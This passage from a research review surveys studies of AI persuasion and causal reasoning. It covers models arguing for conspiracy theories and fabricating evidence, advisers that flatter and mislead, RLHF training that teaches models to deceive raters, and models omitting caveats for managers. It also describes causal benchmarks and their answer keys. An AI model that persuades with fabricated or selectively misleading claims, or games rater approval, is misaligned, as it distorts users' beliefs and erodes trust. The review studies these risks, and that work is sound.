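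This matters for causal explanations because they can include many facts. An account of the crash can include the 5.5% fall, the number of ballot measures, Nvidia's loss on the Wednesday and what Meta's president said about data centres. A reader can check all of these, but none of them shows that the market would not have fallen if the vote had gone the other way. If each fact makes the account more persuasive, a writer can make a causal claim very convincing without offering any evidence for the claim itself.

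### Conspiracy theories about real events

Hackenburg and colleagues could grade the supporting claims but not the conclusions, because political opinions can't be marked right or wrong. Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026), in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, studied conspiracy theories, which are nearly all false. Each of 3,996 Americans named a theory they were unsure about and discussed it with an AI system, which argued either for or against it. Some of the theories concern single events, such as the claim that the attacks of 11 September 2001 were an inside job, so this experiment is the closest of these to testing explanations of wars and crashes.

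In the first experiment, a version of GPT-4o without its safeguards argued for or against a conspiracy theory. Arguing for the theory raised participants' belief in it by 13.6 points out of 100, and arguing against it lowered belief by 12.1, a difference that could have been due to chance. Participants rated the arguments for the conspiracy as stronger and said they had learned more from them. The results were much the same with the ordinary version of GPT-4o. Arguing for the truth did produce large changes in belief more often: 16% of those who heard the case against the theory moved by 40 points or more, compared with 7% of those who heard the case for it.

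The researchers then told the model to use only accurate arguments. Its arguments against the theories stayed almost as persuasive, but the increase in belief from its arguments for them fell to 4.6 points. The increase fell partly because in some conversations the model started listing accurate facts and ended up arguing against the conspiracy. Some increase remained because a model can mislead with true statements by choosing suggestive ones and leaving out their context. In the ordinary GPT-4o experiment, the quarter of pro-conspiracy conversations whose claims were most accurate still raised belief by 11.5 points. A judge who checks such an argument sentence by sentence may find very little wrong with it.

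A later experiment tested four models that were among the most advanced at the time, and gave them permission to invent evidence.

| Model told to argue for the conspiracy | Claims that were false | Change in belief (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 88.6% | +16.1 |
| Grok 4 | 82.1% | +20.9 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 40.7% | +23.2 |
| GPT-5.2 | 3.6% | −14.0 |

GPT-5.2 mostly ignored the instruction and argued against the theories, so developers can build a model that resists such requests. Among the other three models, the one with the fewest false claims raised belief the most. Three models are too few to establish a pattern, but this fits the finding in *The levers of political persuasion* that fabrication adds little to persuasion.

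### Advice that is always wrong

People might learn to distrust a bad adviser over time, but the experiments so far gave them only one conversation. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, November 2026) reports four experiments on what happens over five conversations. Participants first answered 30 two-choice questions on physics, probability, logic and general knowledge, such as whether a billiard ball is smoother than the Earth would be at the same size, and got about half right. They then discussed five of the questions with an AI adviser, which argued for an answer the researchers had assigned.

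The adviser built a track record over the first four conversations, in which it was right every time, half the time or never, depending on the group. In the fifth conversation it always disagreed with the participant, and the researchers recorded how often the participant switched to its answer. Some participants learned the correct answer after each conversation, while others received no feedback.

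| Participant's view on the fifth question | Feedback | Switched, if the adviser had always been right | Switched, if it had always been wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsure | Yes | 95% | 61% |
| Unsure | No | 90% | 89% |
| Sure, and correct | Yes | 67% | 21% |
| Sure, and correct | No | 38% | 48% |

Without feedback, the adviser's record made no detectable difference, since the gap between 38% and 48% could easily be chance. The last row is the most worrying because these people were confident of a correct answer, and an adviser that had been wrong four times in a row still persuaded nearly half of them to abandon it. Participants who got feedback learned from it, but not always enough. Among the unsure participants, 61% followed the always-wrong adviser in the fifth conversation, although the group rated its reliability at only 2.5 out of 7 afterwards.

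Trust in the AI advisers began high, and later experience lowered it more clearly than it raised it. In the fourth experiment, AI advisers won 83% of disagreements in the first conversation, while human advisers won 50%. After a perfect record, the AI figure rose only to 90%. That increase might be chance, although one exploratory comparison did find a real gain. Mistakes lowered trust only when participants learned of them from the feedback. Even participants who had resisted an adviser's false arguments earlier in the session did not become warier of that adviser.

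Much of the persuasion came from the argument itself. When the adviser stated an answer without giving reasons, 17% of the confident participants switched, compared with 42% after a conversation. Jones and colleagues also looked for tactics associated with successful persuasion across more than 3,500 conversations. Flattery and misleading statements predicted success. Appeals to authority and acknowledging the other person's point predicted failure, but these two links disappeared when the analysis accounted for all the tactics together. Flattery may partly be a response to someone who is already changing their mind, but it still predicted success when the researchers looked only at the adviser's opening message. The result for misleading statements is less certain because the human coders often disagreed about which statements were misleading, which suggests that judges may also struggle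 to spot them.

True answers did have an advantage when participants were confident. The estimated advantage over false answers was about one percentage point for people who were 50% sure of their own view, and 17 points for people who were 90% sure. But people usually ask for an explanation because they are unsure. Believing they had expertise didn't protect participants either, but those who enjoyed effortful thinking were somewhat harder to persuade.

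In these results, the fact that an answer convinced a listener is not good evidence that it is true. In the fifth conversation of the fourth experiment, AI advisers convinced listeners 78% of the time with true answers and 63% of the time with false ones. If an answer starts out equally likely to be true or false, learning that an AI adviser convinced a listener of it raises the probability that it is true to 0.78 ÷ (0.78 + 0.63), or 55%. The same calculation gives 66% for human advisers, who convinced listeners 65% of the time with true answers and 33% of the time with false ones. The difference between AI and human advisers could be due to chance.

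### Training on human approval

The researchers in these experiments had told the models to persuade, but an older study suggested that ordinary training might teach a model to mislead without anyone intending it. Developers commonly use reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people rate a model's answers, a second model learns to predict the ratings, and the developers train the first model to give answers with high predicted ratings. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) applied this training to two small models, one that answered questions about long stories and one that wrote programs. People then had three minutes to judge an answer or ten to judge a program.

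After the model was trained, evaluators approved more of its answers, but correctness barely improved. They accepted 65% of its wrong answers about stories, up from 41% before training, and 48% of its wrong programs, up from 30%. They spent as much time as before, or slightly more. The trained model invented more convincing quotations and statistics, contradicted itself less often, and replaced obvious causal fallacies with subtle ones.

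Later work has weakened this evidence. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll examined the code and found that the training process had cut the stories so short that most questions were unanswerable. The model that predicted the ratings was never given the stories. They reran one setting with the full text and a newer model, and training raised accuracy from 49% to 72%. They did not repeat the human evaluation, and the cuts affected only about a third of the programming problems. They also accept that training on approval can create an incentive to mislead.

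The criticism seems right about reading questions, because developers can supply the whole story. But for questions about single events, the flaw in the experiment is normally present in practice too. Neither the model nor the people rating its answer can observe what the market would have done without the vote. If raters can't tell which explanation is correct, training on their ratings will reward whatever sounds correct to them.

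### Showing people the evidence

Some research is more encouraging. In *Show me the evidence*, Warren, Shklovski and colleagues (2026) asked 208 people to work with an AI fact-checker. For each of eight claims, participants saw a verdict of true or false and a figure for the model's certainty, and could open the two documents the verdict was based on. Some also saw a written explanation of the verdict, and others saw an explanation of why the model was certain or uncertain. All participants then chose whether to use the verdict or do more research.

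Participants overwhelmingly named the documents as their most useful source, whether the verdict was right or wrong. They consulted the documents less when they had a written explanation, but went back to them when the explanation seemed thin or flawed. Those who trusted the system more tended to use its explanations, while those who trusted it less tended to use the documents. Warren and colleagues also cite an earlier experiment in which people relied less on wrong answers when the AI system listed its sources. Participants in that experiment opened a source only 22–28% of the time, so the names of the sources may have influenced them more than the contents. In some studies, explanations without documents have helped people use AI advice efficiently, but in others they have led people to accept bad advice.

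Showing readers the documents next to the answer therefore looks worthwhile, and it should help them catch invented quotations and figures. It will help less with an explanation of the crash that quotes only real documents. A reader who opens the analyst's note of 5 November will find that the quotation is accurate, but won't learn from this whether the note moved the market or only gave people a reason to cite afterwards.

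### From checkable questions to single events

Nearly all of these error rates come from tasks with known answers: quiz questions, reading passages, programs and claims that fact-checkers had already examined. Even the theories about 11 September mostly concern who did what, which investigators can settle with documents and physical evidence. Nobody has measured how often people accept a false account of why a market fell, because there is no list of which accounts are false. Any error rate for such questions is an inference from tasks with known answers.

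Results are probably worse for single events. Jones and colleagues found that people needed feedback to recognise a bad adviser, and they note that feedback may never come on historical or political matters. Their participants resisted false answers best when they already knew the right one, but few people are that sure why a war began. In other settings, AI systems arguing for a wrong answer have changed the minds of judges who began with the right one, and a fluent explanation can sway an AI judge too.

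Other differences could make the experiments too pessimistic. In most of them, researchers told the AI system which side to take and often allowed it to lie, whereas a system asked about the crash might list several causes and express uncertainty about how much each contributed. The quiz participants earned nothing extra for accuracy and had little reason to care about billiard balls. Political opinions changed much less than quiz answers, and beliefs about what caused an election result or a war may be more like political opinions.

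Corrections worked well in the conspiracy experiments. After a second conversation in which the AI system rebutted its own false claims, participants in the first experiment believed the theory less than they had at the start. But Costello and colleagues could identify which claims were false. A fact-checker could likewise identify an invented quotation in an account of the crash, but could not determine whether the market would not have crashed otherwise.

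## Tests against published economic and policy studies

In 1998 a group of Israeli daycare centres began fining parents who collected their children late, and lateness increased. The fine seems to have turned an obligation towards the staff into a service that parents could buy. In *Thinking Fast, Thinking Wrong*, Yanjie He (2026) described this policy to AI systems without giving the result, and asked what would have happened to lateness without the fine.

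Several groups now test AI systems by taking an effect that researchers have already estimated, hiding the result and asking for its direction. The estimates come from randomised trials or from natural experiments, in which a new law, a lottery or an accident of timing exposed some people to a cause but not others. The published finding serves as a substitute for an answer key. This method is useful because a system that gets the direction wrong scores zero, however well it argues.

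### Answers that follow from the question

Some benchmarks compute their answers instead of taking them from published studies. CLadder, released in 2023, generates a small diagram of causes with probabilities, turns it into a short story, and produces a yes-or-no question whose answer follows from Pearl's rules for causal inference. The answer key can't be wrong, but the questions cover only what the story states.

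A high score may not show causal reasoning either. Current reasoning models regularly exceed 90% on CLadder, but Clarke, Karn and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Causal Reasoning in LLMs*, found that the program generating the questions leaves clues to the answers. Many questions about average effects can be answered by comparing the first two probabilities in the text. A simple statistical classifier that used only surface features of the wording got 87% right. When the researchers deleted the causal diagram and the background from the questions, which should have made many of them unanswerable, the scores of five leading models fell by between 0.6 and 4.2 percentage points.

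*CounterBench*, by Chen, Singh and colleagues, contains 1,200 questions about cause and effect among invented things, such as "Ziklo", so that models cannot answer from their training data. Clarke and colleagues found that leading models scored 49–52% on it, no better than chance. Those scores may exaggerate the weakness, because Chen and colleagues had raised the score of an older model, Gemini 1.5 Flash, from 68% to about 90% by prescribing the steps it should follow. In any case, the questions do not test knowledge of real subjects such as minimum wages or interest rates.

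### Ten thousand findings

In *EconCausal*, Lee, Yun and colleagues (2025) built an answer key of 10,490 findings from 2,595 papers. Each paper had appeared in the working paper series of the National Bureau of Economic Research, an American research organisation, and later in one of eight leading economics or finance journals.

A language model read each paper three times and listed the causes and outcomes that the authors connected. The team kept the pairs that appeared in at least two readings and labelled each by majority vote as a significant increase, a significant decrease, no significant effect, or mixed results. Each finding also had a description of its setting of up to 100 words. Three other models then scored the findings against the papers, and the team discarded the 27% with poor scores.

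Three economics professors, two of whom co-wrote the study, checked a sample of 206 findings. They approved 83.5% of the findings before the last filter and 86.6% of those that passed it, a small improvement. They gave the label for the direction of the effect a passing score in almost 98% of cases, and objected more often that a finding wasn't one of the paper's main claims.

The researchers tested 19 models, including Gemini 3.1 Pro, GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6. When the question described a single setting, the best models predicted the label correctly about 84% of the time in economics and 83% in finance. A classifier based only on which words occurred in the question was correct 47% of the time, so the models were using more than vocabulary.

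The harder questions paired two studies of comparable causes and outcomes. For example, a model was told that a higher subsidy had increased insurance take-up in an experiment in Jiangxi, China, and then had to predict the effect of subsidies on an American insurance exchange. Across 415 such pairs the models averaged 75%, while a system that simply repeated the first study's finding would have scored 70%. In the 124 pairs where the two studies had different labels, the models averaged 44%.

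To test whether the first study caused the problem, Lee and colleagues asked the same questions without it, and again with an unrelated study in its place.

| Related study's finding | No study shown | Unrelated study shown | Related study shown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same as the correct answer | 83% | 79% | 88% |
| Different from the correct answer | 56% | 52% | 44% |

An unrelated study slightly reduced accuracy in every case. A related study improved accuracy when it agreed with the correct answer, but reduced it more than an unrelated one when it didn't. Gemini 3.1 Pro was much less susceptible than the other models and still got 81% of the mismatched pairs right.

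An AI system with a search engine often has to explain one event using studies of others. If it is asked whether a higher minimum wage reduced employment in one city, it may find an excellent study of another city, quote it accurately and still reach the wrong conclusion.

The models also had trouble with false precedents. When the researchers changed the first study's finding to an incorrect one without telling the models, average accuracy was 64% for commercial models and 50% for open ones. In nearly half of cases, a model's answer depended on which incorrect finding it had seen. More reasoning didn't reliably help. In a smaller test on 100 questions, raising the amount of reasoning from low to high, or switching it on, lowered accuracy by about ten points on average, because the models agreed with the false finding more often.

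The most worrying weakness is in identifying null results. The models identified only 19% of the findings of no significant effect, compared with 78% of the increases and 64% of the decreases. Convincing but wrong explanations often name a cause that made no difference, and a model that predicts an effect for every cause is poorly suited to catching that error. Models may also give an answer when they lack the information to do so. When the researchers removed the description of the setting and offered "unknown" as an answer, GPT-4o, an older model, chose it less than 10% of the time.

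Three economists' scores provide a rough check on whether the questions are fair. Each answered ten questions of each kind under the same conditions as the models. The economists got 47% of the mismatched pairs right, while the commercial models averaged 36% on the same questions. On single settings in economics, the economists scored 36% and the models 56%. With false precedents, the economists scored 23% and the models 50%. Ten questions per person is far too few for a ranking, and many of the questions were outside the economists' fields. Still, economists evidently can't read the answers off the descriptions, and false precedents mislead them too.

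### Questions that divide left and right

Errors matter more if they all point the same way. In *Ideological Bias in LLMs' Economic Causal Reasoning*, Lee, Yun and colleagues (2026), largely the same team, looked for findings on which supporters of government intervention and supporters of free markets would expect different results. For example, free-market supporters expect a minimum wage to reduce hiring, while interventionists expect employment to stay about the same. Four language models stated what each side would predict for each of the 10,490 findings. The models were given the paper's title but not the result, so they may have recognised some of the papers. Their majority votes marked 1,056 findings as contested. The published result matched one side's prediction in 878 of these: the interventionist one in 507 cases and the free-market one in 371.

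All 20 models tested did worse on contested questions than on the rest. Seventeen did better when the published result favoured intervention than when it favoured markets. Commercial models averaged 72.5% in the first case and 64.1% in the second, and open models averaged 66.1% and 51.9%. The gap was about 20 points in health care but only one point in trade.

The three exceptions did better when the result favoured markets: Claude Opus 4.6 by 3.3 points, Claude Sonnet 4.6 by 0.9 and Gemini 3 Flash by 0.4. Their mistakes also leaned towards the market side. The smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 did almost 13 points better on the interventionist results, so not every Claude model shares this pattern.

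To check whether results that favour markets are just harder to predict, the researchers had GPT-5 mini rate the difficulty of each question from 1 to 5. They then compared 352 questions from each side, matched by policy area and difficulty. The average gap shrank only from 10.5 to 9.5 points, and the same number of models, 17, still did better on the interventionist side. The check is useful but not decisive, because GPT-5 mini itself did nearly ten points better on that side and so may not be a neutral judge of difficulty.

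Much of the asymmetry could also come from models having learned which way the literature usually leans, without any ideological bias. The published result favoured intervention in 57.7% of the 878 cases, and the models predicted the interventionist result 59.5% of the time, counting only answers that matched one of the two sides. A system that knew nothing about any particular question but guessed "intervention" 57.7% of the time would be right on 57.7% of the interventionist results and 42.3% of the others, a gap of 15 points. Lee and colleagues showed that the gap persists after they account for whether an effect is an increase or a decrease, but that doesn't account for the lean of the literature as a whole. The benchmark also can't show whether the literature leans this way because intervention tends to work or because of what economists choose to study and journals choose to print.

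### Forty policies, eight thousand answers

The benchmark with the daycare fines is much smaller, but its cases are well known and anyone can inspect the whole answer key. It contains 40 policies. Four models each considered every policy ten times under each of five prompts, for a total of 8,000 trials. Each case is labeled obvious if the result is what most people would expect, counter-intuitive if it is the opposite, and ambiguous if one could argue either way.

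The overall accuracy of 79.6% tells us little. Fourteen of the cases were yes-or-no questions, on which the models scored 98.7%, but the correct answer to all fourteen was "no". A system that says "no" to everything would have scored 100%. The other 26 cases offered a choice of increase, decrease or no significant change, and accuracy there was 69.3%. The prompt made an enormous difference:

| Prompt | All 26 three-way cases | The 8 counter-intuitive ones |
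|---|---|---|
| Plain question | 72% | 70% |
| "You are an experienced econometrician" | 53% | 65% |
| Think step by step | 93% | 84% |
| List mechanisms and confounders, then answer | 94% | 85% |
| Some analysts see no effect | 34% | 42% |

The study's figures don't support its main claims very well. It claims that models fail when the truth is counter-intuitive, and that intuitiveness matters more than the choice of model or prompt. Across all the prompts, however, accuracy on the three-way questions was 68.2% for obvious cases and 69.0% for counter-intuitive ones. To show that intuitiveness matters, the study relies on a statistical model in which about two thirds of the remaining variation lay between cases. But that model had already accounted for the three intuitiveness labels, so the labels don't explain this variation.

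There were also only eight counter-intuitive cases. Two of them, the daycare fines (39%) and laws allowing people to carry concealed handguns (38%), were exceptionally hard. The other six must have averaged about 79%, well above the obvious cases.

The labels are unreliable because educated readers evidently differ over which results are surprising. As a check, three people with backgrounds in economics, statistics and medicine predicted the results of all 40 studies. Their agreement, measured by kappa, was 0.32, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

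Part of the headline result does hold up. Step-by-step prompting raised accuracy by 27 points on the obvious cases but only 14 on the counter-intuitive ones. The interpretation He prefers is that the model's first intuition anchors the reasoning that follows. That may be right, but the wording of the questions suggests another possibility. The models had to predict what would have happened *without* the policy, which reverses the direction of the effect. A model answering without step-by-step prompting might miss this reversal and get an obvious case wrong. On the daycare case, a model that wrongly predicts that fines reduce lateness, and also misses the reversal, will answer "decrease", which is correct. Prompting that prevented missed reversals would therefore help most on the obvious cases. Asking the models directly what each policy did would show which interpretation is better.

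The last prompt in the table is the closest to our question about convincing but wrong explanations. It mentioned unnamed analysts who attributed the changes to existing trends, other policies or the wider economy, and asked whether the model agreed. The analysts were fictitious and gave no evidence, but accuracy fell to about what random guessing among three answers would produce. (The test is a little harsh, because "no significant change" was never the correct answer to a three-way question, so deferring to the analysts was always a mistake.)

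Taking the most common of ten answers raised accuracy on the counter-intuitive three-way cases only slightly, from 69% for single answers to 71.9%. Voting removes errors that vary from one attempt to the next, but these models kept making the same ones. The choice of model mattered far more, with GPT-5.2 getting 94% of the three-way questions right and GPT-4.1 only 52%.

### Cautious scholars and confident consultants

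All these tests require a direction, although the right response to weak evidence is often to withhold one. In *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution*, Okumura (2026) wrote six scenarios about companies that had adopted AI, each with a correlation that doesn't establish causation. In one, staff wrote reports 40% faster after their firm adopted generative AI, but the firm also improved its workflow at the same time, which could explain the gain.

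Four models received the same figures with two different requests. When asked to examine the data academically from a causal perspective, they named a specific reason for doubt, such as a confounder or reverse causation, in 92–100% of answers. When asked to advise managers on what to do, they did so in only 7–18%. Nearly all the cautious advice came from one of the six scenarios, in which the manager asked how to judge the matter. In the other five, where the manager wanted a recommendation or a way to present one, one answer in 200 was cautious.

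Okumura then added one sentence, "Please reconsider this judgment from the perspective of causal relationships." The share of cautious answers rose to between 73% and 100%, depending on the model. The models were evidently able to raise the objections but hadn't done so until prompted.

The contrast comes partly from the prompts, since the academic version told the models to think about causation and the practical one didn't. Claude Opus 4.7 scored all the answers, including its own, although Okumura rescored 50 of its practical answers by hand and agreed on 90%. The scoring also rewards any specific doubt, whether or not the model drew the right conclusion from it. Still, it seems right that a manager who asks for something to present at a meeting will get an explanation without the caveats that the same system would have given a professor.

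### How good is the key?

The AI models may have been trained on the papers that the test questions came from. In the EconCausal study, Lee and colleagues showed the models 68 questions and asked which paper each came from. Gemini 3.1 Pro correctly gave the title, an author and the journal for 78% of the questions, Gemini 3 Flash for 59% and Gemini 2.5 Pro for 47%. These three models were also the best at predicting results in economics.

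More capable models are presumably better at both recognising a paper and predicting its result, which may explain the link between the two across models. Within each model, recognising the paper had no reliable connection with getting the answer right. The researchers also tried 101 pairs in which the paper to predict came out after August 2025. Commercial models did about five points worse than on the main set, with Gemini 3.1 Pro falling from 91% to 82%, while open models did one point better. Memory probably helps, but it doesn't seem to explain everything. Results from later models support this. In *Can Artificial Intelligence Forecast Treatment Effects in Economics?*, Vivalt (2026) found that GPT-6 Astra and others could predict trial results released after their training data ended.

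Publication bias, the preference of journals for striking results over null ones, is harder to deal with because it distorts the key itself. Suppose researchers study 200 policies, of which 100 work and 100 do nothing. They detect 80 of the policies that work and, by chance, also report effects for five that don't. Journals publish all 85 of these results but only a fifth of the 115 null results (23), so the key has 108 entries. A system that always predicts an effect, and gets the direction right, scores 79%, although it is wrong about half of the policies. A system that is right about every policy scores 92%. The two systems' scores differ by only 13 points, although their accuracy across all 200 policies differs by 50.

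These numbers are invented, but the labels in EconCausal are mostly increases and decreases, and we would expect models that learned from such a literature to score poorly on null results, as these did. Testers could reduce the problem by giving equal weight to each kind of result, but they can't recover unpublished studies, and a finding of "no significant effect" may only mean that the study was too small to detect one.

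Some entries in the key are disputed. For the concealed handgun laws, the benchmark uses a 2019 study which found that they increase violent crime, but researchers still debate the question, according to its limitations section. The models did worst on this case, at 38%, and some of their "errors" may be defensible readings of a divided literature. The 40 cases also include the effect of legal abortion on crime and the effect on the labour market of the 1980 Mariel boatlift, which brought many Cuban refugees to Miami. Economists have argued about both for decades. Even expert teams analysing the same data can reach different conclusions, so a single paper is a weak basis for judging answers to a contested question.

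Even a correct finding may not apply to the next case. Of the 415 pairs of comparable studies in EconCausal, 30% had different labels, and in 50 pairs one study found an increase and the other a decrease. Vivalt measured this more precisely with older data on development programmes such as cash transfers, predicting each study's result from the other studies of the same programme and outcome. The average error was 0.17 standard deviations, or 17 points on an exam where about two thirds of pupils score within 100 points of the average.

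So far we have only moved from one average to another. Explaining a single event requires a further step, which the answer key usually can't help us check. Most of its entries are averages over many people, firms or places, and these don't determine the effect in any single case. German reunification, one of the 40 policies, is one exception because it is a single event, but any estimate of its effect rests on an untestable assumption, as we saw with synthetic control.

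The tests also grade only the direction of the effect, not the explanation. A system that correctly predicts that lateness rose gets the same mark whether it recalled the paper, reasoned about how fines change obligations, or relied on a false assumption about Israeli traffic.

Suppose economists had proved that technology shares fall, on average, when opponents of data centres win an election. An AI system using this finding would have predicted the right direction for November 2026. Afterwards, it could have attributed the crash to the vote or written that the market was about to fall anyway. The answer key would contain only "decrease", which is consistent with both explanations.

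## Tests in worlds that can be run again

Published studies mostly report averages, but a computer game can show both of Holland's outcomes for a single case. The player saves the game, changes one fact and plays on, then reloads the save and plays on without the change. Several research groups have used such worlds to score people and AI systems on what-if questions, hoping that good judgment in a game carries over to history.

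### What if the river had dried up?

Intelligence agencies learn from their failures by asking what would have prevented them. An agency that decides its analysts should have double-checked an assumption is making a claim about what would have happened if they had. IARPA, the research arm of the US intelligence community, set up a programme to find out how accurate such claims are. According to IARPA's *Forecasting Counterfactuals in Uncontrolled Settings (FOCUS)*, there had been little research on this, and so little evidence that agencies were drawing the right lessons. Because nobody can rerun history, IARPA had hundreds of people make predictions about complex simulations.

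Quartz's *How individuals and companies can get better at making decisions* describes the first round, in which four teams competed. One team consisted of 30 superforecasters, who had scored in the top 2% in earlier tournaments on world politics. Over a year they answered 100 questions about four simulations: the strategy game Civilization V, a chess variant, a world of spreading species and a pandemic.

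For one question, the computer had played Civilization V against itself for 500 turns, and the Incas had finished first. The forecasters received a 57-page report on the game and had to judge what would have happened if the river around the Inca capital had been dry from the start. Ezra Karger, then a doctoral student in economics, began with the 50 practice games that the team could run. Each had six civilisations, so he had 300 cases from which to work out how often different outcomes occurred. Elaine Rich, a retired pharmacist, began by condensing the report to about 200 words. They turned to the river only after this, searching players' forums and questioning teammates who knew the game. They also considered whether a weaker start might have helped the Incas, because their rivals would have attacked somebody else.

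The other teams tried different methods. Students of intelligence analysis at Mercyhurst University served as the control group and got no extra training. The contractor Raytheon BBN recruited members of the public in Dayton, Ohio, and took them through eight steps that alternated between working alone and talking to teammates, to keep them from agreeing too soon. Charles River Analytics' *The “What If” Continuum* describes the fourth team's plan to help analysts generate alternatives, so that they wouldn't follow only the course of events that past outcomes suggest.

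Quartz credits the superforecasters' success to their habit of combining general frequencies with the details of the case. Widmer, Summerville and colleagues studied Raytheon BBN's approach in *A Crowd of 'Crowds Within'*. They had teams of three spend twelve hours on 18 questions. Each member identified at least five causal factors, made a first forecast, discussed it with the others and revised it. The researchers then compared other ways of combining the members' forecasts against a simple unweighted combination.

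| How the researchers combined the forecasts | Change in error (minus is better) |
|---|---|
| Included several forecasts from each member | −0.0066 |
| Gave more weight to members who followed the process | −0.0052 |
| Gave more weight to members with high numeracy and reasoning scores | −0.0023 |
| Gave more weight to members who were confident in themselves | −0.0009 |
| Gave more weight to members who were accurate about what did happen | +0.0019 |
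| Gave more weight to members in whom teammates had confidence | +0.0034 |

The best method kept each member's earlier forecasts, although the final one should have been better informed. Widmer and colleagues point out that members had done most of their causal reasoning before the first forecast. The bottom two rows, which matter more for our question, show that relying on the people whom teammates trusted made the forecasts slightly worse, as did relying on those who were most accurate about the factual outcomes. These differences are tiny and some may be due to chance, but they don't suggest that the most trusted teammate has the best idea of what would have happened otherwise.

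The answer key may also not match the question. The question about the Incas was a true counterfactual, on Pearl's third rung, because the forecasters knew how the game had ended. But the researchers measured the river's effect by rerunning the game many times. If each rerun uses new random numbers, the result is the average effect of a dry river, and these particular Incas may have owed their empire to a lucky battle that the reruns don't repeat. Programmers can reuse the same random numbers in both branches, which is like keeping the hidden coin fixed in our toy example. Once the branches diverge, though, a battle may take place in only one of them, and from then on the same random numbers are applied to different events.

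### Social scientists in artificial societies

FOCUS scored only forecasts, but a related programme run by DARPA, the US defence research agency, scored explanations too. DARPA's *Ground Truth* says the programme was set up because little is known about how accurate the methods of social science are, or whether the connections they find are causal. Four teams built artificial societies that simulated urban life, financial governance, disaster response and geopolitical conflict. Two research teams studied these societies much as social scientists study real ones, by collecting data and running experiments, and then drew diagrams of what caused what. Their diagrams could be checked against the correct ones, which the builders had.

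*What can simulation test beds teach us about social science?* (Naugle, Krofcheck and colleagues, 2022) reports 24 attempts, covering two teams, four societies and three rounds, and the results were poor. Between 0% and 43% of the causal links that a team proposed in each attempt were real, and no team found more than 27% of the links that existed. The teams were much better at identifying which variables mattered. At least half of the variables they named in every attempt were real, so an account of these societies could easily have named the right factors but connected them wrongly.

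The teams also had to predict what would happen. Naugle (2020) lists sample questions, including whether a certain individual will survive the hurricane and how popularity changes if the richest 10% lose $500. Teams with better causal diagrams did not make significantly better predictions. They may have largely ignored their diagrams when predicting, or the diagrams may have been too poor to help. Causal understanding did play some role in statistical models that combined several factors, but this is weak evidence because there were 22 candidate factors and only 18 results to explain.

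### One Freeciv game with two futures

Karger later helped build a similar test for AI systems. *ForecastBench-Sim* (Lee, Merrill and Karger, 2026) uses Freeciv, a free game modelled on the Civilization series. Computer players start a game, and at turn 60 the program saves it and writes a report of about 300 lines, with tables of each civilisation's cities, money, technologies and armies, and a map for every ten turns. An AI system reads the report and answers questions about later turns, up to turn 270. In one world, a civilisation called Komi had 19 cities at turn 60, and the system had to estimate how likely Komi was to have more than 25 at turn 240. The computer players continue the game without the AI system seeing it, and the results provide the correct answers.

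On the ordinary questions, without any intervention, the average Brier scores of nine models ranged from 0.220 for GPT-5.1 to 0.313 for Gemini 2.5 Flash. The weakest model would have done better by always answering 50%. The models could read the reports, since all nine scored below 0.032 on questions about turn 60 itself. They had more trouble with the distant future, where the average score rose from 0.205 for turn 90 to 0.287 for turn 210. They also underestimated disasters. In a related analysis, about half of the treasuries at the latest turns ended up below a level that should have been too high only one time in ten. (These were all 2025 models, and current ones may do better.)

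The researchers create a second future by copying the saved game and changing one fact in the file. They either changed a civilisation's government to a republic or added 500 gold to its treasury. The program plays on from both the original and the altered save, so each branch has its own outcome. The model has to forecast the altered game without knowing how the original turned out, so the question is about an intervention, the second rung of Pearl's ladder of causation, rather than a full counterfactual.

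The appendix defines a measure called intervention gain. The model makes a baseline forecast, without being told of the change, and a conditional forecast, after being told. Both face the outcome in the changed world:

intervention gain = error of the baseline forecast − error of the conditional forecast.

Suppose a model gives Komi a 40% chance of passing 25 cities, then raises it to 60% when told that Komi has become a republic. If Komi does pass 25 in the changed world, the squared error falls from 0.36 to 0.16, a gain of 0.20. All nine models had positive average gains across the questions, from 0.029 to 0.057 for the republic and from 0.013 to 0.062 for the gold.

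A model can get a gain without any causal understanding. Suppose it gives a probability of 90% at first and 70% after being told about the republic, and Komi fails to pass 25 cities in either world. The gain is 0.81 − 0.49 = 0.32, although the republic made no difference to the answer. A model that moves its forecasts toward 50% whenever a question contains an "if" could get gains like this without using any information about republics.

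The researchers checked for this with a placebo, an "if" clause that changed nothing. Claude Opus 4.5 scored 0.169 without the clause and 0.165 with it, so the wording alone had almost no effect. When the clause introduced the republic, the model scored 0.360. Lee and colleagues take this as evidence that it was responding to the content of the change. That seems right, but 0.360 is far worse than 0.169, and worse than always answering 50%, which is hard to reconcile with the positive gains elsewhere. Opus 4.5 was not one of the nine models, though, and the changed world may also have been harder to predict, in which case the baseline forecast could have scored even worse there. The placebo test shows only that the model reacted to the news of a republic, not that it reacted sensibly.

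A more direct measure would compare a model's predicted difference between the two worlds with the actual difference. One run of each world isn't enough, because Komi may lose a city in one of them through bad luck. Lee and colleagues suggest playing each starting position many times and scoring forecasts against how often each outcome occurs. They call the causal part of their benchmark a demonstration, and ranking models by it would be unwise.

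### Rerunning a language model

Researchers can also rerun a language model on the same prompt with one detail changed and see whether it behaves the same way. In *Would This Change Your Answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) built a system called CHIVE that does this for thousands of odd responses, most of them to prompts from real conversations.

In one case, the model Gemma 3 had to explain some code containing a function called randomNum(max, min). It said that randomNum(10, 2) returns numbers from 2 to 9, when the correct range is 2 to 11. It made this kind of mistake in 26 of 30 attempts. An investigating AI system, Claude Opus 4.6, tested whether the names "max" and "min", which suggest a range, caused the mistake. When it renamed them "a" and "b", the mistake occurred in only 1 of 30 attempts. It also tested rival explanations, including that the surrounding code was responsible,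 but the mistake was just as common without that code.

The mistake was 26 times as common with the original names. If we take the frequencies at face value, the formula from the first section gives a probability of necessity of at least 1 − 1/26, or about 96%. So for any given one of the 26 wrong answers, we can be fairly sure that the names made the difference.

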